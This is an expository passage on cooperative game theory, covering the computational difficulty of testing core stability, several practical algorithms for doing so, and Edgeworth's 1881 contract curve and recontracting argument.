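|---|---|---|
| Every worth in a full list | Easy, but the list is enormous | Easy, but the list is enormous |
| Roads, none making a loss | Easy | Always |
| Roads, some making a loss | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Rules for who is present | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Useful partnerships only | Easy | NP-complete |
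| Useful partnerships and the total for N | Easy | Easy |
| The same, but only N can transfer utility | Easy | NP-complete |

How hard the core is to compute therefore depends on the type of game and how it is described. Different descriptions suit different games. Roads cannot describe a simple majority vote, for example, because each road's income depends on only two cities.

Bodwin lists further hardness results, including some for games about locating shared facilities and for hedonic games like the one with the three students. In games about sharing the cost of the cheapest network that connects a set of users, a core division always exists, but testing whether a given division is in the core is still hard. Even when a core outcome is known to exist, it may be hard to find. Bodwin cites a result by Shiva Kintali and others that no polynomial-time method can replace Scarf's procedure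 unless all the problems in a class called PPAD are easy. Every problem in PPAD has a solution that can be reached by following a path, as Scarf's procedure does, but the path may be extremely long.

### Could the players find a deviation?

Bodwin thinks the number of coalitions weakens the core as a theory of behaviour. The usual argument is that an outcome outside the core will not last, because some group would do better by leaving. If the players might need 36 years to find that group, it is unclear why anyone should expect the group to leave.

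Deng and Papadimitriou had similarly argued that there is something unfair about a standard of fairness that takes a supercomputer to apply. They also appealed to bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that real people have limited time and ability to reason. They thought a good solution concept should not require too much computation.

The objection applies only to outcomes outside the core, which might last because limits on computation keep groups from finding a profitable deviation. No group can gain by leaving an outcome in the core, however well it searches. This is some reassurance to anyone designing an agreement, but the designer and the members may be unable to tell that the agreement is in the core. A group could then leave because it wrongly believes it would do better.

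Players may also know more than an outside tester. In the example with the secret majority, the tester needs so many questions because nothing suggests where to look. The members of T might already have worked together and know what they can do together. Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a service that sets employees' pay so that rivals cannot hire away whole groups. It would rely on salary databases or a manager's estimates of what each group could earn elsewhere. A manager would probably consider a department before an arbitrary selection of people from across the company.

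Dividing the search among the players would help much less. If 60 players each had a computer making a billion checks a second and split the work evenly, the search would still take about seven months. They need some information about which groups are promising.

Hardness results also concern the worst case, so a problem can be NP-complete even if most of the instances that people meet are easy. Deng and Papadimitriou's proof uses carefully chosen incomes for the roads to two artificial cities, and real road networks may look nothing like that. As Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity, P ≠ NP is compatible with programs that work well on the problems people care about. This reply is reasonable, but the case for the core then depends on the kind of game. Someone who predicts that a group will leave should have some reason to think that the group could discover that it would gain by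 leaving.

Bodwin responds with a test for economies with public goods that requires solving a number of optimisation problems roughly proportional to the number of players. The test starts with everyone and repeatedly removes a player who cannot take part in any deviation, until it finds a blocking coalition or runs out of players. Bodwin suggests that people might search in much the same way, by dropping whoever seems to contribute least. The secret-majority example does not rule out such a test, because the example depends on changing one coalition's worth without affecting any other, whereas in Bodwin's economies the same continuous utility function determines what every coalition can achieve.

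Other solution concepts can have the same problem. The bargaining set is harder to check because it allows players to answer objections with counter-objections. To show that a division is outside it, one must name an objection and then show that no counter-objection exists, which may require another search through the coalitions. Deng and Papadimitriou conjectured that this puts the problem in a class believed to be harder than both NP and co-NP, even for graph games, and Greco and colleagues proved the conjecture. The Shapley value of a graph game is easy to calculate, but calculating it does not establish whether a group would leave.

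A theorist could also define stability so that only coalitions the players are able to form count. If only groups of up to four people could organise, 50 players would have 251,175 coalitions to consider instead of 1.1 × 10¹⁵. That limit might be realistic for neighbours who have to find one another by conversation, but it would not be for workers whose union could organise 26 of them as easily as four.

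## Ways to test stability without listing every coalition

Someone who knows how coalitions get their worths can often test a division x without checking most of them. It is enough to find the coalition with the largest excess, v(S) − x(S), because if that coalition cannot block, no other can. In several kinds of game, a computer can test stability in far fewer than 2^n steps.

### Convex games

Convex games, in which players never add less to larger coalitions, are the ones that satisfy

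v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T), for all coalitions S and T,

where the empty group is worth 0. Now let f(S) = x(S) − v(S), the excess with its sign reversed. Since x(S) is just a sum of shares, f satisfies the same inequality with ≤ in place of ≥. Mathematicians call such a function submodular. The coalition with the largest excess is the one that minimises f, and a computer can minimise any submodular function in polynomial time. *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (2025) cites a 2009 algorithm by J. B. Orlin that does this.

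Suppose each pair of towns could save 30, all three could save 100, and the proposed division is (5, 10, 85). Towns 1 and 2 would get 15 together, so they can block. But a search that starts with the empty group and adds one town at a time, only if that lowers f, would miss this coalition. f is 0 for the empty group, 5 for town 1 alone and 10 for town 2 alone, and it falls to −15 only when both join.

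The remedy is to let each town join to a degree between 0 and 1. To extend f to these degrees, we add the towns one at a time from the highest degree to the lowest, multiply the change in f at each step by the degree of the town just added, and sum the results. If towns 1 and 2 join to degree t and town 3 stays out, the total is 5t − 20t = −15t, which falls as soon as t rises above 0. When f is submodular, the extended function is bowl-shaped, so going downhill leads to its lowest value. Some ordinary coalition, with each town fully in or out, always attains that value. With n towns, each evaluation uses the worths of only n coalitions.

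The tester has to know from the way the worths arise that the game is convex. Changing a single coalition's worth can make the game non-convex, so confirming convexity from the worths alone could take as long as checking every coalition for a deviation.

Many natural games are not convex. *Least cores in energy community games* (Bigi, Fioriti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which producers 1, 2 and 3 can supply 1, 2 and 3 units of electricity, and a single consumer can use 5½. A company called an aggregator has to manage the exchange. Suppose each unit shared is worth 1 and joining is free. Producer 2 adds 2 to the value of a community made up of the aggregator, the consumer and producer 1, but only 1½ if producer 3 is already a member, because the consumer can use only 5½ of the 6 units then available.

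### Prices for pooled resources

In a linear production game, which Guillermo Owen studied in 1975, players pool resources to make products that sell at fixed prices. Suppose three bakers own flour and sugar. A cake takes 1 kilo of each and sells for 5. A loaf takes 1 kilo of flour and sells for 2.

| Baker | Flour (kilos) | Sugar (kilos) | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 12 |
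| C | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Together they can make five cakes and three loaves, which sell for 31. The payments come from the dual of this production problem, which looks for a price f for flour and a price s for sugar:

minimise 8f + 5s, subject to f + s ≥ 5 and f ≥ 2.

The constraints require the ingredients of each product to cost at least what the product sells for. The solution is f = 2 and s = 3, and at these prices the ingredients are worth 31 in total. Paying each baker the value of their ingredients gives the division in the table.

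No coalition can block this allocation. Whatever a group of bakers makes, the ingredients are worth at least as much as the products, so the group's sales cannot exceed what its members already receive. The calculation has one price for each resource, however many bakers there are.

These prices give one core division but do not test others. For example, the division (20, 4, 7) is also in the core, although no solution of the dual produces it. The method also requires divisible products. In the earlier example with three chopsticks, the dual price of a chopstick is ½. Paying everyone that price would take 1½, but the only pair they can sell brings in 1. Fixed costs cause a similar problem. Bigi and colleagues prove that an energy community always has a core when joining is free, but may not have one when members pay an admission fee.

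### Short lists of coalitions

Conitzer and Sandholm's description of a game requires checking only the coalitions it lists. If, in a game with 60 firms, no group of more than three achieves anything new by working together, the list has at most 36,050 entries, compared with about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ possible coalitions.

Checking only the listed coalitions also works without transferable utility, because if an unlisted coalition could make all its members better off, any of the listed coalitions within it could do the same for its own members.

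Whoever writes the list has to know that it is complete. The test will miss any group whose advantage nobody has noticed, as in the example of the secret majority.

### Adding coalitions as they are needed

Constraint generation starts with a short list of coalitions and extends it. *Optimal Sharing and Fair Cost Allocation of Community Energy Storage* (2020) describes three steps: find the best division for the coalitions on the list, search for the coalition with the largest excess under that division, and add it to the list. The steps repeat until the search finds no unsatisfied coalition.

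When the three towns divide 100, the best division is defined as one that gives every listed coalition the largest possible margin over its worth. The list starts with the three single towns.

| Round | Coalition just added | Division | Largest excess of any pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | (33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓) | 13⅓, for towns 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Towns 1 and 2 | (45, 45, 10) | 5, for towns 1 and 3 |
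| 3 | Towns 1 and 3 | (60, 30, 10) | 0, for towns 2 and 3 |

The third division is in the core, so we can stop without adding the coalition of towns 2 and 3 to the list. This is partly luck, because in round 3 the division (70, 20, 10) gives the listed coalitions the same margin of 10, but towns 2 and 3 could block it. Adding their coalition to the list leads to the nucleolus, (53⅓, 33⅓, 13⅓).

With three towns, we can find the largest excess by checking every pair, but a large game has too many coalitions for that. A coalition's worth is often the solution to an optimisation problem, such as finding the cheapest delivery routes. In such cases, a solver can find the largest excess by choosing the coalition's members and their joint plan at the same time, using a yes-or-no variable for each player. *Fair cost allocation for ridesharing services* (2019) uses a similar search to divide the cost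 of shared rides. *Enabling inter-area reserve exchange through stable benefit allocation mechanisms* (2019), which concerns electricity networks, credits the approach to Hallefjord and others in 1995. It also notes that the method calculates a coalition's worth only when it is needed, which would help greatly in a case like the Swedish water project.

The search can be as hard as the original problem. In a graph game, for example, it may require finding a loss-making cut, which is NP-hard. A quick but imperfect search can still find a blocking coalition, but failing to find one does not prove that the division is stable.

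*Flow Games with Public Arcs* (2026), which studies networks where players own some of the links and everybody can use the others, shows that an efficient way of finding the worst-off coalition at each stage is enough to compute the nucleolus in polynomial time. In practice the nucleolus can still be slow to compute, because it requires solving a series of linear programs, up to roughly one for each player. *Enabling inter-area reserve exchange* rejects running constraint generation for each program as too slow when there are many areas.

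### Mapping the core from inside

Someone who expects to test many divisions of the same game could map its core first. In *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games*, Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano (2025) choose random weights for the players and find the core division with the largest weighted total. That division is normally a corner of the core. They repeat this with new weights and fill in the space between the corners they find.

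One of the test games divides the income from a museum pass among 11 museums. Its core has 683 corners. On average, solving 1,000 linear programs took six seconds and found 366 corners, which enclosed 97.5% of the core's volume. Finding every corner took about ten hours. For a non-convex game with 13 players, solving 25,000 programs took more than an hour, and the corners found enclosed only 76% of the core's volume.

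Any division inside the map is stable, while one outside it may or may not be. The method saves work on the corners, but each of its linear programs still includes a constraint for every coalition, 8,191 of them for 13 players.

### Bodwin's theorem for public goods

Bodwin's test for public goods, where outsiders do no work for a coalition that leaves, rests on a theorem about the core. If an outcome is a list of how much work each person does, it is in the core exactly when it meets three conditions:

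- It is Pareto efficient.
- Nobody could do better by working alone.
- The set of outcomes that nobody prefers to it is path connected, which means that a continuous route within the set joins any two of its members.

Suppose three neighbours look after a park. Each hour that neighbour 1 or 2 works is worth 2 to the other and 1 to neighbour 3. Working h hours costs either of them h². Neighbour 3 is a poor gardener whose work costs 1 an hour and is worth only 0.1 an hour to each of the others. They agree that neighbours 1 and 2 will work 1.8 hours each and neighbour 3 not at all. Neighbours 1 and 2 then get 3.6 − 3.24 = 0.36 each, and neighbour 3 gets 3.6.

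The agreement is Pareto efficient, and nobody could get more than 0 alone. But neighbours 1 and 2 could leave, work one hour each and get 1 each.

The third condition detects this. Suppose we try to reduce everyone's work gradually to zero without making anybody better off than under the agreement. If t is the longer of the times that neighbours 1 and 2 work, whoever works less gets at least 2t − t². That is more than 0.36 whenever t is between 0.2 and 1.8, so every route from 1.8 hours down to zero makes somebody better off, and the set is therefore in two separate pieces.

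If a route down to zero exists, no coalition can block. To see why, first suppose that some members of a coalition work more than they agreed to when they deviate. If they did that extra work while everybody else kept to the agreement, they would gain at least as much as in the deviation, and everybody else would gain too, so the agreement would not have been Pareto efficient. Therefore nobody works more in any deviation than under the agreement.

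At the start of the route down, everyone works at least as much as in the supposed deviation, and at the end nobody works. So at some point, some member of the coalition must be doing exactly the work they would do in the deviation, while everybody else does at least as much as they would. That member is at least as well off as in the deviation, and so better off than under the agreement. But nobody on the route is better off than under the agreement, so the deviation cannot exist.

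### Removing one player at a time

Bodwin's algorithm uses convex programs, optimisation problems without misleading local solutions, which computers can usually solve well. Two of them check that the agreement is Pareto efficient. The algorithm then starts with a group of all the players and repeats two steps:

1. Find the levels of work, none above the agreed level, that make the smallest gain of any group member as large as possible, with everyone outside the group doing nothing. If this gain is positive, the group can block.
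2. Otherwise, start from those levels and find a way of reducing the members' work that benefits none of them. Follow it until somebody's work reaches zero. That person would do no work in any deviation, so remove them from the group.

If nobody is left, the agreement is in the core. With 60 people, the test requires solving at most 122 convex programs. In the park example, neighbour 3 already does no work and leaves the group first. The next round shows that neighbours 1 and 2 could gain 0.64 each.

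The theorem makes two strong assumptions about utility. It must be continuous and concave, so that extra work brings diminishing returns, and more work by one person must benefit everyone else. A neighbour who disliked a tidy park would violate the second assumption, and so would side payments, since a payment benefits only the person who receives it. The algorithm also requires exact solutions to the convex programs.

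Bodwin describes an approximate version of the test for when exact solutions are not available. It distinguishes core outcomes from those where some coalition could give every member at least a chosen amount more. It needs an upper limit on how much each person can work, and it may take much longer if small changes in work can change utility a lot. Bodwin could not determine whether that slowdown ever happens in most rounds.

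An outcome is much easier to check if raising or lowering everyone's work by the same small percentage would leave everybody's utility unchanged, to a first approximation. Because of diminishing returns, scaling everyone's work down proportionally to zero then never makes anyone better off, so a straight line to zero is a suitable route. These outcomes are the Lindahl equilibria, which people would reach if they could truthfully report and trade the benefits of one another's work. Bodwin proves that, when utility is differentiable, they are the only core outcomes that can be verified from the effects of small changes alone.

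### Testing a random sample

A tester who knows nothing about how the worths arise can still test coalitions drawn at random. If at least 1% of coalitions could block a division, the chance that 1,000 independent draws all miss them is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. This bound holds for any number of players.

Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015), in *Learning Cooperative Games*, introduced a version of the core based on this idea. They regard the lack of information about coalitions' worths as a bigger obstacle to using the core than the computation. For some probability distribution D over coalitions and some small number q, they require

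Pr(x(S) ≥ v(S)) ≥ 1 − q, when S is drawn from D.

To find such a division, they draw a sample of coalitions and compute the payments with the lowest total that satisfy every coalition in the sample. If the sample is large enough, these payments will very probably satisfy most other coalitions drawn from D. Their total never exceeds what it would take to satisfy every coalition, so the players have enough to cover it whenever the core is nonempty. If the core is empty, the total may be more than the players have. For the towns with only 85 to divide, it could be as high as 90.

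Finding a division takes a larger sample than testing one, because the division depends on the sample and may fit it by chance. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) gives a sample size, for a related method, that is proportional to

((n + 2) log(1/q) + log(1/r)) / q²,

where r is the acceptable chance of failure. With 50 players and both q and r at 1%, this is about 2.4 million, times a constant that the theorem does not specify.

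The guarantee depends heavily on D. If every coalition of 50 players is equally likely, only about one draw in 84,000 will have ten members or fewer. A division could easily pass the test even if every pair of players could block it, and pairs are often the easiest groups to organise. Balcan and colleagues suggest drawing from coalitions that have actually formed, assuming future ones will be similar. This is sensible if groups form for reasons unrelated to the division, but a group that leaves because it has found it can do better on its own is not a random draw and may never have formed before.

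### Adjusting shares one sample at a time

Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, avoid solving a large linear program. Their simplest method gives each member of a coalition that receives too little the same increase, then lowers everyone's share equally to restore the total. For the three towns, the equal split leaves towns 1 and 2 together 13⅓ short. Raising each of their shares by 6⅔ and then taking about 4.4 from every town gives roughly (35.6, 35.6, 28.9). The pair is then 8.9 short, and repeating the process for all the coalitions leads towards the core.

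That method cycles through every coalition, so Gemp and colleagues also give versions that use random batches. For one of these, they prove that the expected shortfall shrinks at least as fast as the number of steps to the power −¼. At that rate, halving the expected shortfall would take sixteen times as many steps.

They tested their main algorithm, which searches for the least core, on 2,500 voting games with 100 players. Each player had between 1 and 100 votes, and a coalition won a prize of 1 if it had enough votes. They compared the algorithm with a linear program based on 500 to 16,000 sampled coalitions, giving both methods the same running time. Their algorithm usually came closer to stability, but the linear program sometimes did better when a coalition needed about half the expected total votes to win.

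Gemp and colleagues measured the error as the largest excess among 50,000 sampled coalitions. This can understate the true error, since the sample leaves out almost all the coalitions. For these games, though, a computer can find the exact error. The coalition with the largest excess is normally the winning coalition whose members together receive the least. To find it, the computer can add players one at a time and record the smallest combined share of any group with each number of votes. This takes about a million steps, since the players have at most 10,000 votes in total.

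### When one coalition matters

Some machine learning researchers treat features or training examples as players and use the least core to score how much each contributes to a model's output. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) examines how sampling affects these scores when some players are harmful only in rare coalitions.

In their six-player example, four useful players contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14 to any coalition, and two "distractors" contribute 5 each. If the four useful players work together without either distractor, they earn a bonus of 60, for a total of 100. All six players together get only 50.

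The harm done by the distractors shows up in the worth of only one coalition. If a sample omits that coalition, each sampled coalition's worth is the sum of its members' contributions, and paying each distractor 5 appears stable. When all coalitions are included, every least-core division gives the two distractors a total of −20.

In their experiments, sampling made harmful players harder to identify under every rule they tried for choosing a division from the least core, while useful players remained much easier to identify. A score can therefore look accurate for most players and still be wrong about the harmful ones.

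Kera and colleagues propose a method that keeps every coalition but replaces the largest excess with a smooth approximation,

η log Σ exp((v(S) − x(S)) / η),

where the sum covers every coalition except N. The approximation is too high by at most η times the logarithm of the number of coalitions in the sum. For any positive η, exactly one division minimises it, and as η approaches zero, that division approaches a version of the nucleolus that allows negative shares. In their experiments it was faster than computing the nucleolus by a series of linear programs, with only small errors. But with many players the sum has too many terms to calculate directly.

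## Edgeworth's contract curve and final settlements, 1881

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth described a special case of the core, long before anyone defined it for games in general. He asked how far self-interest determines the terms on which people will trade, and concluded that two traders alone could settle on any of a wide range of terms. Extra traders narrow the range, because some of them can abandon a proposed bargain and make a better one among themselves.

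### The quarrel with Jevons

Edgeworth started from William Stanley Jevons's *Theory of Political Economy* (1871), which gave equations for exchange between two parties. Suppose X owns one unit of good a and Y owns one unit of good b. Each has utility √(ab), where a and b are the amounts of the two goods that person ends up with. X and Y rank bundles as Ann and Ben ranked bread and cheese, and both have a utility of 0 if they do not trade.

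The efficient trades leave X with equal amounts of the two goods, (t, t), and Y with (1 − t, 1 − t), where t ranges from 0 to 1. X's utility is then t and Y's is 1 − t, so X prefers a higher t and Y a lower one.

Jevons's equations allow only t = ½. They require that, when trading stops, X and Y value a little more of good a at the same amount of good b, since otherwise both could gain by trading further. Any t between 0 and 1 satisfies this condition. But Jevons also required the last small portions to change hands at the same rate as the total amounts. At the end X and Y value the goods one for one, so the totals must also be exchanged one for one. X gives 1 − t of a and receives t of b, so t = ½.

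Donzelli (2011), in *The Law of Indifference, Equilibrium, and Equilibration in Jevons, Walras, Edgeworth*, traces this extra requirement to Jevons's "law of indifference". Jevons wrote that in an open market at any one moment, "there cannot be two prices for the same ...". Edgeworth accepted the law for a market full of competitors, but saw no reason why two isolated people should obey it. X and Y might first trade 0.5 of a for 0.1 of b, and then 0.2 of a for 0.2 of b. Both gain at each step, and they finish at t = 0.3, where no further trade can help them both.

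It is doubtful that Jevons had two isolated people in mind. Edgeworth read Jevons's pair as a typical couple with "a class of competitors in the background". Creedy (1979), in *Edgeworth's Contribution to the Theory of Exchange*, supports this reading with a passage in which Jevons describes a consumer who must buy at current prices and can hardly affect them. HET Website's *Indeterminacy of Contract* instead criticises Jevons for thinking that a single rate of exchange was easier to explain between two parties than among many, when it is harder. Donzelli shows that both readings are possible because Jevons's "trading body" could be one person or the whole population of a continent, and Jevons never settled which his equations described.

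### Edgeworth's definitions

Edgeworth assumed that everyone acts from self-interest, either with or without the consent of others affected. He called acting with their consent "contract" and acting without it "war". Competition involves both. People who have made a contract are at peace until some of them recontract, which means making a new contract without the others' consent. For example, an auctioneer who has provisionally sold to one bidder recontracts when somebody bids more.

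The field of competition consists of everyone who is willing and able to recontract about the goods in question. At an auction, the field is the auctioneer and anyone prepared to beat the last bid, so it shrinks as the price rises.

A settlement is a contract that "cannot be varied with the consent of all the parties to it". A final settlement is a settlement that "cannot be varied by recontract within the field of competition". The first definition covers only changes that everyone would agree to, much as Pareto efficiency does. The second also covers changes made by a group that forms a new contract and leaves somebody out. Edgeworth called contract indeterminate when there are indefinitely many final settlements.

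He also listed four conditions for a perfect field of competition. Each person can recontract with any of an indefinitely large number of others, and can deal with indefinitely many of them at once. Each can also recontract without a third party's permission, and make a contract without a third party having to join it. Much of the book is about what happens when one of these conditions fails.

### Deriving the contract curve

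Suppose X gives Y an amount x of good a in exchange for an amount y of good b. Let P(x, y) be X's utility and Q(x, y) be Y's. From any proposed trade, X would welcome small changes in some directions and refuse them in others. Edgeworth called the boundary between these directions the line of indifference, because a small step along it leaves X's utility unchanged.

Y has a line of indifference through the same point. If the two lines cross, some directions are better for both people, and they will agree to move. They can no longer agree on any change when the lines coincide and the two people prefer opposite sides.

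A small change (dx, dy) alters X's utility by P_x dx + P_y dy, where P_x is the rate at which P changes with x. Along X's line of indifference this is zero, so the slope of the line is −P_x/P_y. The slope of Y's line is −Q_x/Q_y. The two slopes are equal when

P_x Q_y − P_y Q_x = 0.

This is Edgeworth's equation for the contract curve. In the example, P = √((1 − x)y) and Q = √(x(1 − y)), so the slopes are y/(1 − x) and (1 − y)/x, which are equal when x + y = 1. Therefore, if X receives t of good b, X gives up 1 − t of good a and keeps t, ending with the bundle (t, t).

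Edgeworth's equation is a single condition on two unknowns, x and y, so it normally leaves a curve of possible trades. He expected competition or ethical motives to supply the further conditions needed to choose among them.

Textbooks now draw the curve inside a rectangle called an Edgeworth box, whose sides show the total amount of each good. Edgeworth's own figure had only two axes, which showed the amounts exchanged. The economist Vilfredo Pareto published the full box in 1906.

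### Crusoe and Friday

Edgeworth uses the example of Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday. A contract specifies how much Crusoe pays and how much Friday works. The contract curve consists of the contracts that no change would improve for both men.

Only part of the curve is acceptable to both Crusoe and Friday. Each man has an indifference curve through the point of no trade, made up of the contracts he considers no better or worse than no contract. These two curves cut the contract curve at two points, and the acceptable part lies between those points. Edgeworth wrote that Friday, at the end worse for him, would as soon drop the bargain and perhaps work by himself.

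Between these ends, any move along the curve helps one man at the other's expense. Both want an agreement, but Edgeworth held that even someone who knew exactly what each man wanted could not predict the terms, which would depend on how well each man bargained. He disliked this indeterminacy because it encouraged people to hide what they would accept and to practise "objectionable arts of higgling".

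HET Website points out that the conclusion depends on Edgeworth's rule for rejecting offers. Under its interpretation of recontracting, Friday can refuse an offer only if he has a better alternative. Between the two ends he has none, so he cannot get a higher wage by refusing. A different bargaining rule, such as a fixed order of making offers, might still single out one contract.

### A second X and a second Y

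Edgeworth next added a second pair of traders with the same goods and preferences as the first. He first showed that both pairs must trade on the same terms. Suppose one pair is at t = 0.3 and the other at t = 0.6. The X in the first pair gets 0.3 and the Y in the second gets 0.4. If these two traded with each other at t = 0.45, they would get 0.45 and 0.55, so they would, as Edgeworth put it, "rush together, leaving their partners in the lurch".

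Now suppose both pairs agree on t = 0.2. Each X gets 0.2 and each Y gets 0.8. One Y could make a new contract with both Xs. These three people own two units of a and one of b, and could divide them as follows:

| Trader | Good a | Good b | New utility | Old utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First X | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| Second X | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| One Y | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.8 |

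All three gain, so they can block the original agreement. The other Y, whom Edgeworth described as "left out in the cold", now has nobody to trade with and will offer the Xs better terms. Edgeworth argued that this competition brings everyone back to the contract curve, at a point at least as good for the Xs as the one they had just reached. Here, t is at least 0.28 at that point. If one Y can still gain by leaving with both Xs, the process repeats.

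To find where it stops, we can add up the utilities of the three people who leave. With this utility function, if they all hold the goods in the same proportions, their utilities add up to √(2 × 1), or about 1.414. No other division gives a higher total, and they can share this total in any way. Under the original agreement, their utilities add up to 2t + (1 − t) = 1 + t. They can therefore all gain exactly when 1 + t is less than about 1.414, so they can block every t below about 0.414.

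By the same reasoning, one X can leave with both Ys whenever t is above 0.586. No other group can block a t between these limits. An X and a Y already get a total of 1, which is all they could get alone. Traders of one type all own the same good, so they gain nothing by trading among themselves, and all four together are already trading efficiently. The final settlements with two pairs therefore run from 0.414 to 0.586, whereas with one pair they run from 0 to 1.

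Creedy explains the argument with a simpler deal, but it gives the wrong limit here. In it, the Y who leaves trades the same amounts as before and the two Xs share the other side of the deal, so each X makes half the original trade. Both Xs gain from this only if t is below ⅓. But after such a deal the Y would hold equal amounts of the two goods while the Xs would hold much more a than b, so the three could gain by trading again. Edgeworth allowed for this by requiring the three to reach a point on what he called the supplementary contract curve, where they could not improve their new contract. His equations give a limit of 0.414.

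With a third pair, two Ys can leave with three Xs, and the range shrinks again. Edgeworth argued that as the number of pairs grows without limit, the range shrinks toward a single point, where everyone trades as if at a common price. Later economists proved this claim in much more general settings. Edgeworth also considered traders who were similar but not identical. Each possible couple then has its own contract curve, and he expected competition to narrow the outcomes in much the same way.

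In *The Rationale of Exchange* (1884), Edgeworth used this argument to explain why people trade at prices. At ninepence an hour, an artisan might choose to work six hours a day. Under perfect competition, an employer could not insist on twelve hours for twice the money. Employers acting as one body might be able to, provided the artisan preferred those terms to giving up the trade. Edgeworth admitted that convenience was probably a more important reason for using prices, since complicated business would be difficult without them.

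### Combinations and arbitration

Edgeworth's argument depends on one Y being free to leave without the other. Suppose the two Ys form a union and agree to act only together. Neither Y can then leave alone with both Xs, so the agreements with t below 0.414 become final settlements again. One X can still leave with both Ys, so t cannot rise above 0.586. The final settlements now run from 0 to 0.586, and all the new ones are better for the Ys.

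This is a small case of Edgeworth's general result that people who combine stand to gain. He used it against economists who thought unions could not help their members. He replied that a union's members might be better off even if it reduced total output, because employers could bear the loss and because workers care about how hard they work as well as what they earn.

Adding more traders does little to narrow the range of final settlements if each person can deal with only one other. Edgeworth imagined a market in which no servant can have two masters and no master can employ two servants. He argued that the terms are as indeterminate with many masters and servants as with one of each. Under this restriction, one Y in the example could no longer trade with two Xs, so every t from 0 to 1 would be a final settlement.

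Edgeworth expected indeterminate contracts to become more common as unions and cooperatives spread. People would then want a principle of arbitration, and he proposed choosing the settlement with the greatest total utility. In the numerical example, this principle would not pick out one settlement, because the utilities of X and Y add up to 1 at every point on the contract curve.

### The curve and the core

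In the example with one pair, the contract curve and the core coincide only because neither trader gets any utility without trading. Suppose instead that X starts with 0.8 of a and 0.2 of b, and Y starts with the reverse. The contract curve still runs from t = 0 to t = 1. But each trader now has a utility of 0.4 without trading, so the core contains only the part from t = 0.4 to t = 0.6.

With two traders, the core is the part of the contract curve that both would accept, and with more traders it is the set of final settlements, which is usually smaller. In the original example with two pairs, every trader would accept any point on the curve over no trade, but only the points between 0.414 and 0.586 survive recontracting.

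Edgeworth did not distinguish these terms consistently. He first used "contract curve" for all the points that satisfy his equation. He then separated a "pure" part from an "impure" part, where the lines of indifference coincide but both people want to move the same way, so they would not stay there. In the Crusoe example he wrote that the settlements form the contract curve, "or rather, a certain portion of it", which he called the "available portion". Soon afterwards he wrote about the limits of the contract curve as if the curve ended where the available portion does.

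"Settlement" has a similar problem. Edgeworth's definition includes a contract that leaves Friday worse off than no contract, as long as Crusoe would refuse to change it. But Edgeworth counts only contracts that both would accept as settlements between Crusoe and Friday. "Final settlement" is also not quite clear for two people, because neither has anyone else to recontract with. The HET Website deals with this by treating a refusal to trade as recontracting with oneself.

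Later writers added to the confusion. Peter Newman, in a 1965 book, used "contract curve" for the acceptable part alone and "efficiency locus" for the rest. Writers now more commonly call the whole set of efficient trades the contract curve and reserve "core" for the trades that no group can block.

### Early readers

The economist Alfred Marshall, in *Review of F.Y. Edgeworth's Mathematical Psychics* (1881), saw "clear signs of genius" in the book. He explained the contract curve accurately and accepted that bargaining skill affects what workers and Irish tenants get, though he did not think this entirely new. His main reservation was about barter, because he thought most economic questions were easier to study through the money price of one good. He also hoped Edgeworth would not let the mathematics carry him away from the facts.

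Jevons, in *Review of Edgeworth's Mathematical Psychics* (1881), also praised the book's originality but called it one of the most difficult he had ever come across. He discussed Edgeworth's views on happiness, population and the position of women at some length. He did not answer the argument that two traders have no determinate rate of exchange.

Marshall and Edgeworth disagreed about barter in 1891, partly because Marshall had used a special case without explaining it. In that case, the value of an extra unit of one good stays constant for each trader, as it does for money under transferable utility. The contract curve is then a straight line. The traders will agree on how much of the other good to exchange and bargain only over the payment.

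Edgeworth's relations with the French economist Léon Walras were worse. In Walras's theory, prices are announced and then adjusted until supply equals demand. Edgeworth complained in an 1889 review that Walras's equations described an equilibrium but not how anyone would reach it. In a letter of March 1890, which HET Website quotes, Walras named Edgeworth among mathematicians who knew too little economics and "talk a lot of nonsense". The economist Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz defended Walras in print, and Edgeworth published a reply.

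These disputes concerned two-person barter and how prices adjust. They did little to develop the argument about groups that leave, which economists largely neglected until Martin Shubik connected it with game theory in 1959.

### Did the traders hand over the goods?

Whether Edgeworth can be read as a forerunner of the core depends on what happens to the goods while people are still recontracting. Suppose X and Y carry out the first trade described earlier, 0.5 of a for 0.1 of b, and cannot reverse it. X now has a utility of 0.22 and Y has 0.67. Neither will accept less, so they can only end up with a t between 0.22 and 0.33. This rules out the even split, which was available at the start. The core describes the possible outcomes only if people's endowments stay the same until they reach a final agreement.

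Donald Walker argued in 1973 that Edgeworth's contracts led to real exchanges, and that Edgeworth sometimes assumed the uniform price he was supposed to explain. Creedy (1980), in *Some recent interpretations of Mathematical Psychics*, rejects both claims. Edgeworth's auctioneer agrees to sell only if nobody bids more, so no goods have changed hands when a higher bid arrives. The uniform price comes from a passage in which dealers hand lists of their demands to a "market-machine", and Edgeworth was contrasting this with bargaining between two people.

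Creedy seems right about the price, but the evidence about exchange is more mixed. Just after his example of the auctioneer, Edgeworth described a landlord who finds a new tenant when a lease expires, and by then the old tenant has already used the land.

Donzelli finds three different processes in Edgeworth's writings. People may make a series of small, irreversible trades, as Edgeworth supposed in discussing Marshall's example of apples and nuts. They may discuss trades without carrying any out until they reach one that lasts. Or they may make real contracts that expire each day and start again the next day with the same resources, as a worker hired by the day has just as much labour to offer tomorrow. Donzelli argues that only the last two can apply to more than two traders. Both leave endowments unchanged, so Creedy's interpretation works for the larger markets, where recontracting by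 groups matters, although Walker still had some reason to complain of inconsistency.

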